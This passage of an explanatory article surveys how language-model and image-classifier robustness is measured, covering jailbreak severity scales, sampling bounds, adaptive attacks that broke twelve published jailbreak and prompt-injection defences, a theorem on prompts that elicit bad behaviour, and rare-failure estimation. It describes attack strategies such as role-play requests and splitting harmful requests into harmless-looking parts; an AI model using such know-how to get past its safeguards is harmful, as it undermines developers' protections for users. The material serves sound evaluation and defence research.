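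Assessors may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

The grade can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour is CJS-0. Likewise, posting a secret technique online raises its discoverability score. The grade therefore helps in deciding how urgently to respond, but it measures present risk as well as the model's robustness.

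The levels also can't simply be added or averaged, because Anthropic intends each one to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks. Ten CJS-1 jailbreaks would then be much less serious than one CJS-4 jailbreak, even though their level numbers add up to 10.

Someone still has to assign the scores on a severity scale, and each score takes more expertise than a yes-or-no verdict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers often contest the severity of jailbreaks reported by outside researchers. With a shared scale, both sides would at least be arguing about the same four scores. They would still have to decide who assigns them, and a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores.

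## Testing an unlimited set of inputs with a finite sample

Every measure described so far depends on the inputs that somebody tried, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of just 20 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. Each extra token multiplies the total by 100,000, and in a conversation the input includes all the earlier messages. An agent's input also includes whatever its tools bring back, such as web pages and emails. Images have the same problem, since a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

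Size alone isn't the difficulty, however. A poll of 1,000 people can estimate a party's share of the vote to within about three percentage points, whether the country has one million voters or one billion. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the party's share and *n* is the number of people asked. The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula, because it hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. But the pollsters do have to choose people at random.

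### What 3,000 failed attempts can show

Suppose testers draw *n* inputs at random from a large collection, and none of them makes the model fail. If a share *p* of the collection causes failures, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

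For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 attempts without a success, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. FAR.AI's minimum price of $14,200 is based on the same calculation with 1,000 draws. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every success. If the judge misses 24% of them, as FAR.AI's did, the bound rises to 0.13%.

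The rule assumes that the test inputs and the inputs the model will later face are random draws from the same collection. Attackers violate this assumption by picking inputs that seem likely to work and changing them after seeing what happens.

Suppose one message in 10,000 asks the homework tutor to play a teacher writing the answer key, and that this request always gets an answer but nothing else does. If the developer replays 3,000 messages drawn at random from pupils' past conversations, there is a 74% chance that none of them makes the request and the tutor gives no answers away. The developer's bound of 0.1% on the failure rate is then correct, since the true rate is 0.01%, but a pupil who has heard about the request can get an answer every time.

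Sampling from all possible inputs would be even less useful. Nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens are gibberish that nobody would send, and even with a failure rate below 0.1%, almost 10⁹⁷ of them could cause failures.

A guided search can find failures after examining a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. Their program could examine at most 51,200 candidate inputs per request and succeeded on 88% of 50 harmful requests.

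### What a failed attack leaves open

Testers can run searches of this kind themselves, but the result then depends on how good the search is. Chen and colleagues describe the measured robustness as an upper bound. If an attack breaks 30 of 50 requests, at most 40% of them are safe from every attack that the threat model allows. If it breaks none, the upper bound is 100%, which holds for any model without testing.

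A search for a successful attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. The success rate of Chen and colleagues' program fell from 88.0% to 8.0% when it ignored the filter during its search, and to 9.3% when the software split text into tokens slightly differently in the search and in the final test. Testers who made either mistake would have reported a block rate above 90%. With up to five times as many steps, the full attack succeeded on 99.3% of requests. Results can also vary by chance. Another version of the program succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of the same requests with three different random seeds.

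The researchers also tried the attack on seven defences, each with three small models. Four of the defences treat an input the same way every time, and with these the models resisted the attack on only 0% to 2% of requests. The other three randomly alter the input before the model reads it, and with these the models resisted on 62% to 88%. (The judge only looked for refusal phrases, so some of the successful attacks may have produced nothing useful.)

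Chen and colleagues doubt that the random defences are as strong as measured. An attacker who can add 20 tokens can change the meaning of a request, so the researchers expect that some additions would defeat the defences and that the randomness only stops the search from finding them. They haven't found any, so the true robustness could be anywhere between zero and the measured figure. To raise the lower end of that range, researchers need a proof that covers every input in a set.

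### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers had faced the same problem years earlier. The best attacks on these classifiers change the image step by step, using a gradient to find the pixel changes that increase the classifier's error fastest.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The developers claimed that all nine withstood attackers with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven hid or distorted the gradient, which made the usual search fail even though adversarial examples still existed. The researchers adapted their attacks to these seven defences and broke six completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that the original papers had set. Four of the seven, tested on their own, left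 the classifier with 0% accuracy.

One of the other two defences trained the classifier on attacks generated throughout training. It kept 47% accuracy against the new attacks, which was consistent with its developers' claims.

The developers of the broken defences had generally used searches instead of fixed lists of images, but the searches were too weak. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs. For example, an attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, because it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so if it succeeds only 80% of the time, the attack is flawed. Random sampling also shouldn't find adversarial examples where a gradient search has found none.

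Two years later, developers were trying to adapt their tests to their defences, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the developers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all 13. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence.

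### Twelve defences for language models

Many developers of defences for language models went back to an even weaker method, the static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack against the particular defence.

A static test can easily give too favourable a result. Suppose the tutor's developer collects 100 known role-plays and trains the tutor until none of them works. The attack success rate on the list is now 0%, but this is little evidence that the tutor would resist a new role-play that a pupil invents and that it wasn't trained on.

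Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how large the error can be. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used four kinds of attack: gradient search, a language model that learned from its successes, a program that kept varying its most promising attempts, and an online contest with over 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they expected to work best. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

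| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% |
| RPO | Extra instructions to the model | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 96% |
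| Protect AI Detector | Separate filter | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check that the attacker doesn't know about | 100% |
| MELON | Check that the attacker doesn't know about | 95% |

A benchmark's ready-made, static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks succeeded against all three defences nearly every time.

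The attack on the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had feedback from the system but no knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped only about a fifth of the successful attacks.

The attackers in this study had some advantages that real ones may lack. When attacking filters, for example, the program saw the filter's confidence in each verdict, which a company could hide from its users. The researchers also gave the attacks a lot of computing power, to test whether each defence could be broken at all, however much effort that took. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite the same results but see the neglect of cost as the central problem. Nasr and colleagues accept that some security depends on how much computation an attack requires, but they don't consider a defence secure if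 a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks. PIGuard's 71%, for example, doesn't show that it is the best of the 12. The results don't give a success rate for commercial systems either, which combine several safeguards. Nasr and colleagues do report that their attacks got past combinations of filters, but they still recommend filters as a cheap way to stop unskilled attackers.

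The gap can be just as large between plain requests and attacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, November 2026) reported that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack. Six months earlier, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* had found that another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, blocked every direct request, while attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of those attacks was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, and it worked unchanged. A static test that included that jailbreak would have revealed the problem, so fixed lists of attacks remain useful for checking whether a developer has repaired known weaknesses.

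### Why language models are harder to test

The standard test of an image classifier is precisely defined. For example, it may check whether an attacker can change the label by altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range. Even this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the equivalent problem for language models is harder to define, solve and evaluate.

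A wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so the goal of eliciting a harmful response is vague. Using a language model to judge responses can also favour some defences over others. If a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful responses, and the defence may get a nearly perfect score without being effective.

Another reason is that the attacker's input has no natural limit. A limit makes sense for images, because someone who replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog hasn't fooled the classifier by getting the label "dog". A jailbreak, however, succeeds if any input makes the model produce forbidden text. Testers still have to exclude trivial cases, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied, and they have no agreed rule for doing so.

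The lack of a limit also makes it harder to search for attacks. A program can change a pixel slightly and see whether the error grows, but it can't change a word slightly. Programs find stronger attacks on image models than people do, but according to Rando and colleagues, the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, whose work is harder to repeat on the next model.

Finally, companies update their models and filters without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system. If the attack success rate has fallen, the model may have become more robust, or the company may have blocked only the published attacks.

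Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but think worst-case robustness has barely improved. The UK AI Security Institute's timings are compatible with both views, since its expert needed far longer to break the newer system but still broke it.

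For scientific work, they recommend problems with clear limits, as in research on images. Researchers could, for instance, limit attackers to adding a prefix of fixed length. Results would then be easier to compare, but a model that resisted every 20-token prefix might still fail against a page-long role-play.

### Whether a long enough prompt can elicit anything

Some researchers have tried to settle by proof whether a successful attack must exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. If P₋(*s*) is the probability that the bad writer produces a text *s*, and P₊(*s*) is the same probability for the good writer, the model produces it with probability

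P(*s*) = α P₋(*s*) + (1 − α) P₊(*s*)

The weight α may be tiny, but it must be above zero. When the model continues a prompt, it in effect infers from the text so far which writer is at work. The odds in favour of the bad writer after a prompt *s* are

(α / (1 − α)) × (P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*))

A prompt that the bad writer is much more likely to produce than the good one can therefore outweigh a small α. Suppose α is one in a million and the bad writer is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the good one to produce each sentence of the prompt. Seven such sentences multiply the odds by about 1.2 million, which makes the two writers roughly equally likely. After nine sentences, the odds are about 66 to 1 in favour of the bad writer.

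The theorem makes this idea precise. It gives each sentence a behaviour score from −1 to +1 and assumes that the bad writer's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever came before. Then there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

β is a lower bound on how strongly each new sentence from the bad writer distinguishes that writer from the good one, averaged on a logarithmic scale. With the example's β of 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 9 sentences when α is one in a million and 13 when it is one in a billion. So training that makes the bad writer a thousand times rarer adds only three or four sentences to the attack.

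Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the two writers from a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly in place of the bad one. From their measurements, they estimated that about three sentences of text from this copy would make the original model behave badly, which was close to the number it took. However, the experiments tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can show in a single sentence. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee that a prompt can make a model write a long and correct set of instructions.

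The theorem requires α to stay the same for texts of every length. People often omit this condition when they summarise the result as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a probability above zero. For example, if a tutor gives the answer away in 1% of its replies, purely at random and whatever anyone has written before, no prompt can raise that probability above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply to this tutor because the chance that it gives answers in ten replies in a row is 0.01¹⁰, and the chance that it does so in every reply keeps shrinking as the conversation grows, so no fixed α above zero is small enough.

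The assumption of a persistent bad writer is more plausible for real models than for this tutor, because real models respond strongly to context. But nobody has shown that this assumption holds for every forbidden behaviour of a given model, or that the two writers remain distinguishable however long the text becomes.

Models can also read only a limited amount of text, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could offer some protection. The protection would be small if β is near their estimates of 5 to 20. If β were 0.01, the prompt would need about 1,750 sentences instead of nine, and a developer could block it with a length limit.

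The theorem extends to a safeguard in which the developer generates *n* responses and shows the user only the best-behaved one. The attacker then needs (ln *n*)/β more sentences, which is about 3.5 in the example if *n* is 1,000. The safeguard fails because a suitable prompt makes nearly all the responses bad, and the system has to show one of them.

A separate filter can reject all 1,000 responses and return a refusal instead. To get past it, an attacker needs an input that makes the model comply and also produces text that the filter lets through. The theorem doesn't show that such an input exists. As with Vassilev's proof, a filter that blocks everything is a counterexample to any such claim about all filters. If a useful filter misses some harmful responses, the system's chance of producing harmful text is above zero, but there may be no prompt that makes that chance large. Evidence about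 filtered systems therefore has to come from tests. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, all four filters failed most of the time.

### Better tests and narrower claims

The developer of a defence is often not the best person to test it. Tramèr and colleagues' 13 cases show that even developers who try to adapt their attacks can miss ones that work. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human attackers exactly how the defences work, and that academics publish their code so that others can try to break it. But independence isn't enough. The independent test behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* used no attacks that adjust to the model's responses.

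A private list of attacks, such as Gray Swan's, is still a static test, and keeping it private helps only for a time. A developer that gets a new score after every release can gradually fit its model to the hidden list, so testers need to replace the items regularly. If they draw a fresh random sample each time, the rule of three applies again, but only to inputs from the same source as the sample.

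Automated attackers cost less than people. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a selection of defences and scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in 100%. The comparison favours the humans, since it counts them as successful if any one of them found an attack. Because a system that withstands the program may still fail against a large group of people, Nasr and colleagues regard resistance to automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient, and they warn developers against using these attacks as a target. A defence tuned to beat one search program would have the same weakness as one tuned to a fixed list of attacks.

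Developers can also make a narrower claim. The tutor's developer could report that ten testers who knew how the filter worked, and had 20 hours each in the chat window, failed to get version 3.2 to reveal the answer to any of 50 questions. This would not show that version 3.3 is robust, or that attackers with 200 hours would fail. But the claim is specific enough for someone to disprove. Athalye and colleagues could refute the claims about image defences because the original papers had stated what the attacker was allowed to do.

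Testers can use the rule of three if they count attackers instead of inputs. If 300 people, chosen at random from those who might attack the tutor, each spend 20 hours on it and all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such people would succeed in that time. Each person may adapt as much as they like, because the random sample is of people. Testers rarely have such a sample, since contests attract volunteers and companies hire experts. A rate just under 1% would also mean nearly 100 successes among 10,000 attackers. If one of them published the attack, the bound would no longer hold for anyone who read it.

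## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A failure that testers almost never see can still happen every day once a model is widely used. Suppose a chatbot fails on one query in a million. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen queries has a 99% chance of finding no failures, because 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99. At 100 million queries a day, the same chatbot would fail about 100 times a day. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million queries without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

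Statistical robustness is a measure designed for such failures. Testers fix a distribution of inputs and ask how likely the model is to fail on an input drawn from it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, start from a score *s*(*x*) for how badly the model does on an input *x*, with failure at zero or above. Their measure is

*I* = Pr[ *s*(*X*) ≥ 0 ], with *X* drawn from the chosen distribution *p*

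*I* lies between the two kinds of measure that testers usually choose from. A block rate is an average over attacks that somebody has already written. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a set, and a single failure violates it as much as a million would. *I* also covers every input that *p* allows, including those nobody has thought of, but it weights each by its probability.

The simplest way to estimate *I* is to draw *n* inputs and take the fraction that fail. The typical relative error is about 1/√(*nI*), so testers would need 100 million queries to estimate a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10%, and ten times as many for a rate of one in ten million.

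### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Webb and colleagues avoid this cost with multi-level splitting, a technique that physicists developed around 1950. It replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of moderately unlikely ones. If *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₖ = 0 are rising levels of the score, then

*I* = Pr[*s* ≥ *L*₁] × Pr[*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁] × … × Pr[*s* ≥ 0 | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁]

The program draws a batch of inputs and keeps the 10% that come closest to failure. It copies these until the batch is full again, then changes each copy at random, rejecting any change that would leave it further from failure than the cutoff for that 10%. It repeats this until enough of the batch fails. Six steps that each keep 10% reach failures with a probability of one in a million, and each further factor of ten takes only one more step.

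Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172, in about three seconds per property. Direct sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest failures. Any failure that splitting finds is proof that the property can fail. If it finds none, it stops at a preset tiny probability, and the conclusion that *I* is below that probability is only statistical.

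The same technique works on commercial language models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model run on for 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, on 1,000 prompts, and kept the tenth with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. Two more rounds raised the level to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. In the last batch, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000, so the estimate was

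0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such response.

Splitting needs a score that rises before the failure happens. Response length is an obvious choice here, but a refusal gives little sign of how close the model came to complying. A perfect score for a half-written response would be the probability that it ends in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that computing this score before the first token already means solving the original problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations as an imperfect substitute and allocates more samples to the half-written responses that look most likely to fail.

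### Importance sampling and internal activations

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw inputs from a different distribution *q* and multiply each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

*I* = average over draws from *q* of [ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if *x* causes a failure, otherwise 0 ]

Suppose one message in a million asks the homework tutor to play a teacher writing the answer key, and only such messages make the tutor fail. If testers instead draw these messages one time in ten, 1,000 draws contain about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the average over all 1,000 draws is about one in a million, which matches the true failure rate.

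The method depends on knowing which inputs to favour. If testers never find the role-play, their estimate is zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this method with activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a failure. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the failure.

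The main version of their method splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples become about 4.3 billion.

The test used networks of one, two and four layers, with eight kinds of random text as input. The "failure" was choosing one particular token next, which had a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the network. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method with artificial samples, and both were more accurate than direct sampling.

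They still see two reasons to pursue activation extrapolation. First, an output's probability can sometimes be estimated without finding an input that produces it. If a model outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of its probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find attacks and train on them, whereas lowering an activation-based estimate might reduce failures that no search has found.

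Later work suggests that the original ranking is less reliable than it looked. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which testers wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The older activation method, which uses artificial samples, tended to overestimate. Their own method, which applies splitting to activations, was the most accurate or tied for most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older activation method did better because its errors tended to be overestimates.

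Activation methods remain far from practical use on large models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that calculating an estimate from a network's structure can be more efficient than sampling, but its result is for networks with random, untrained parameters.

### Rare responses to a single request

Researchers have extended importance sampling to realistic failures more quickly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model's random sampling produces a harmful response to a fixed request. The method shifts the model's activations to create a version that complies more readily, samples from that version, and reweights each response by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and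 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

They also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. The 74% figure may be much too high, because repeated attempts make it more likely that the judge will produce at least one false positive for a request. A random false positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if the model never failed.

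Small changes in wording also had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases it was 19%. The lower figure is uncertain because Angell and colleagues checked their method against only 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm a probability that small.

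### Forecasting the worst of many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. The test measures each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with *p* = 0.1% will probably look safe in a single try, but it is still more informative than a query with *p* = 0.0001%.

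Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. The highest values in large samples often follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each probability to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

which spreads out the tiny probabilities. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores the Gumbel pattern gives a straight line:

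ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives its probability:

ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

*p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

(The paper prints −*b* in place of +*b* in the first of these, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. This power law describes how the highest elicitation probability grows as new queries arrive, while the earlier one described repeated attempts on a fixed list of requests.

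Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000. They generated the queries by telling a language model to seek instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

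| | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the worst query's probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the share of queries above a set risk, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 orders of magnitude | 4.04 orders of magnitude |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. In a smaller test, any response that contained a key piece of the instructions counted, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The larger errors may therefore come partly from the very small probabilities of exact sentences.

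The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a role-play that appears in one query in 100,000, and a line fitted to the scores of ordinary homework questions cannot predict the role-play's effect.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found such errors with real users' messages. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a reply to a toxic message would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although it extrapolated to only about eight times as many messages as were in the test. To reduce the error, they train the model until its worst scores fall on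 the line. On these messages, training one small model typically cut the squared error by a factor of 3.3. The training probably helps most with the kinds of input it includes, so an unforeseen kind could still make the forecast wrong.

### Tolerating a small share of failures

Developers can train image classifiers directly for a limit on the probability of failure. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier as probabilistically robust on an image if it gives the wrong label for at most a share ρ of the allowed changes. With ρ = 1%, it must withstand at least 99% of random changes.

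The reason for tolerating some failures is that training against the worst change usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. In a simple mathematical model with two classes, Robey and colleagues prove that the gap between the best ordinary error rate and the best probabilistically robust one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d* for any ρ above zero, where *d* is the number of values in the input, but doesn't shrink at ρ = 0. It shrinks when ρ is above zero because a random change in many dimensions hardly moves the input in any one direction. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, a random change typically covers about 1/55 of the distance that an attacker could cover by moving straight towards the wrong label.

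Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, allowed changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Against worst-case changes | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training and did best against random changes, but under attack it was no better than ordinary training. It therefore avoids the trade-off with accuracy only by giving up protection against an attacker. Lowering ρ to regain some of that protection reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

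### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The main objection to all these estimates, including the rule of three, is that an attacker changes the distribution of queries. If someone posts the one-in-a-million role-play online and 1% of users copy it, the failure rate rises to one in 100. At 100 million queries a day, the same model then fails a million times a day instead of 100. Webb and colleagues concede that with an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

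Even without an attacker, the measured failure rate can depend as much on the choice of prompt distribution as on the choice of model. Eshra and colleagues built their random prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model. For one Nvidia model, the probability of a runaway response was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. They conclude that a model's failure rate always depends on the inputs, and that their figures don't estimate how often runaway responses occur in real use.

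Many failures, however, involve no adaptive attacker. Some people trigger them by accident, and others try an obvious harmful request but would give up if the model refused. An estimate describes these cases well if its input distribution resembles what such people send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI gets realistic inputs by replaying past conversations with a new model. In a study of GPT-5.4, among types of unwanted behaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. But past conversations can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

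An estimate also limits how high the failure rate could be on a mildly different population of inputs. If no input becomes more than *C* times as likely as it was in the test distribution, the failure rate is at most *C* times the estimated rate, *I*. If *I* is one in a million and *C* is 100, the limit is one in 10,000. But if an attacker always sends a message that had a one-in-a-million probability in the test distribution, *C* is a million and the limit rises to 100%.

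Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. If *I* were smaller than the probability of the least likely input, no input could cause a failure, and the estimate would amount to a worst-case guarantee. If the 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of 20 tokens counted earlier are all equally likely, that probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates against direct sampling only down to about 10⁻⁹.

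## Worst-case robustness within a fixed distance

A failure probability depends on which inputs people send. Researchers who study image classifiers usually avoid this dependence by considering every input within a fixed distance of an ordinary image. A classifier is robust on that image if it labels all of these inputs correctly.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a classifier *f* give an image *x* a chosen wrong label *l*:

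minimise ‖*r*‖₂ such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that every network studied could be made to mislabel images by changes that people could hardly see. On pictures of handwritten digits, a typical change of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made one network mislabel every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for this difference. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 colour values by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by 0.01 in the most damaging direction, the total moves by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5. Random changes of the same size typically move it about 1/55 as far.

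They also proposed limiting how much any one value can change. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which loses any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than that.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the definition into a goal for training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

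Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, *y* for the right label and *S* for the set of allowed changes. The loss *L* is a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. For each image, the attacker picks the allowed change δ that raises the loss the most. The developer then picks the parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average (E).

If the largest loss is small enough for an image, no allowed change can fool the classifier. Developers look for the largest loss with a gradient search, which may miss it. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always ended with similar losses. This suggests that much worse changes are hard to find with gradients, but it doesn't rule them out. On CIFAR-10, their classifier labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack,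 which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

### Three ways to measure a change to an image

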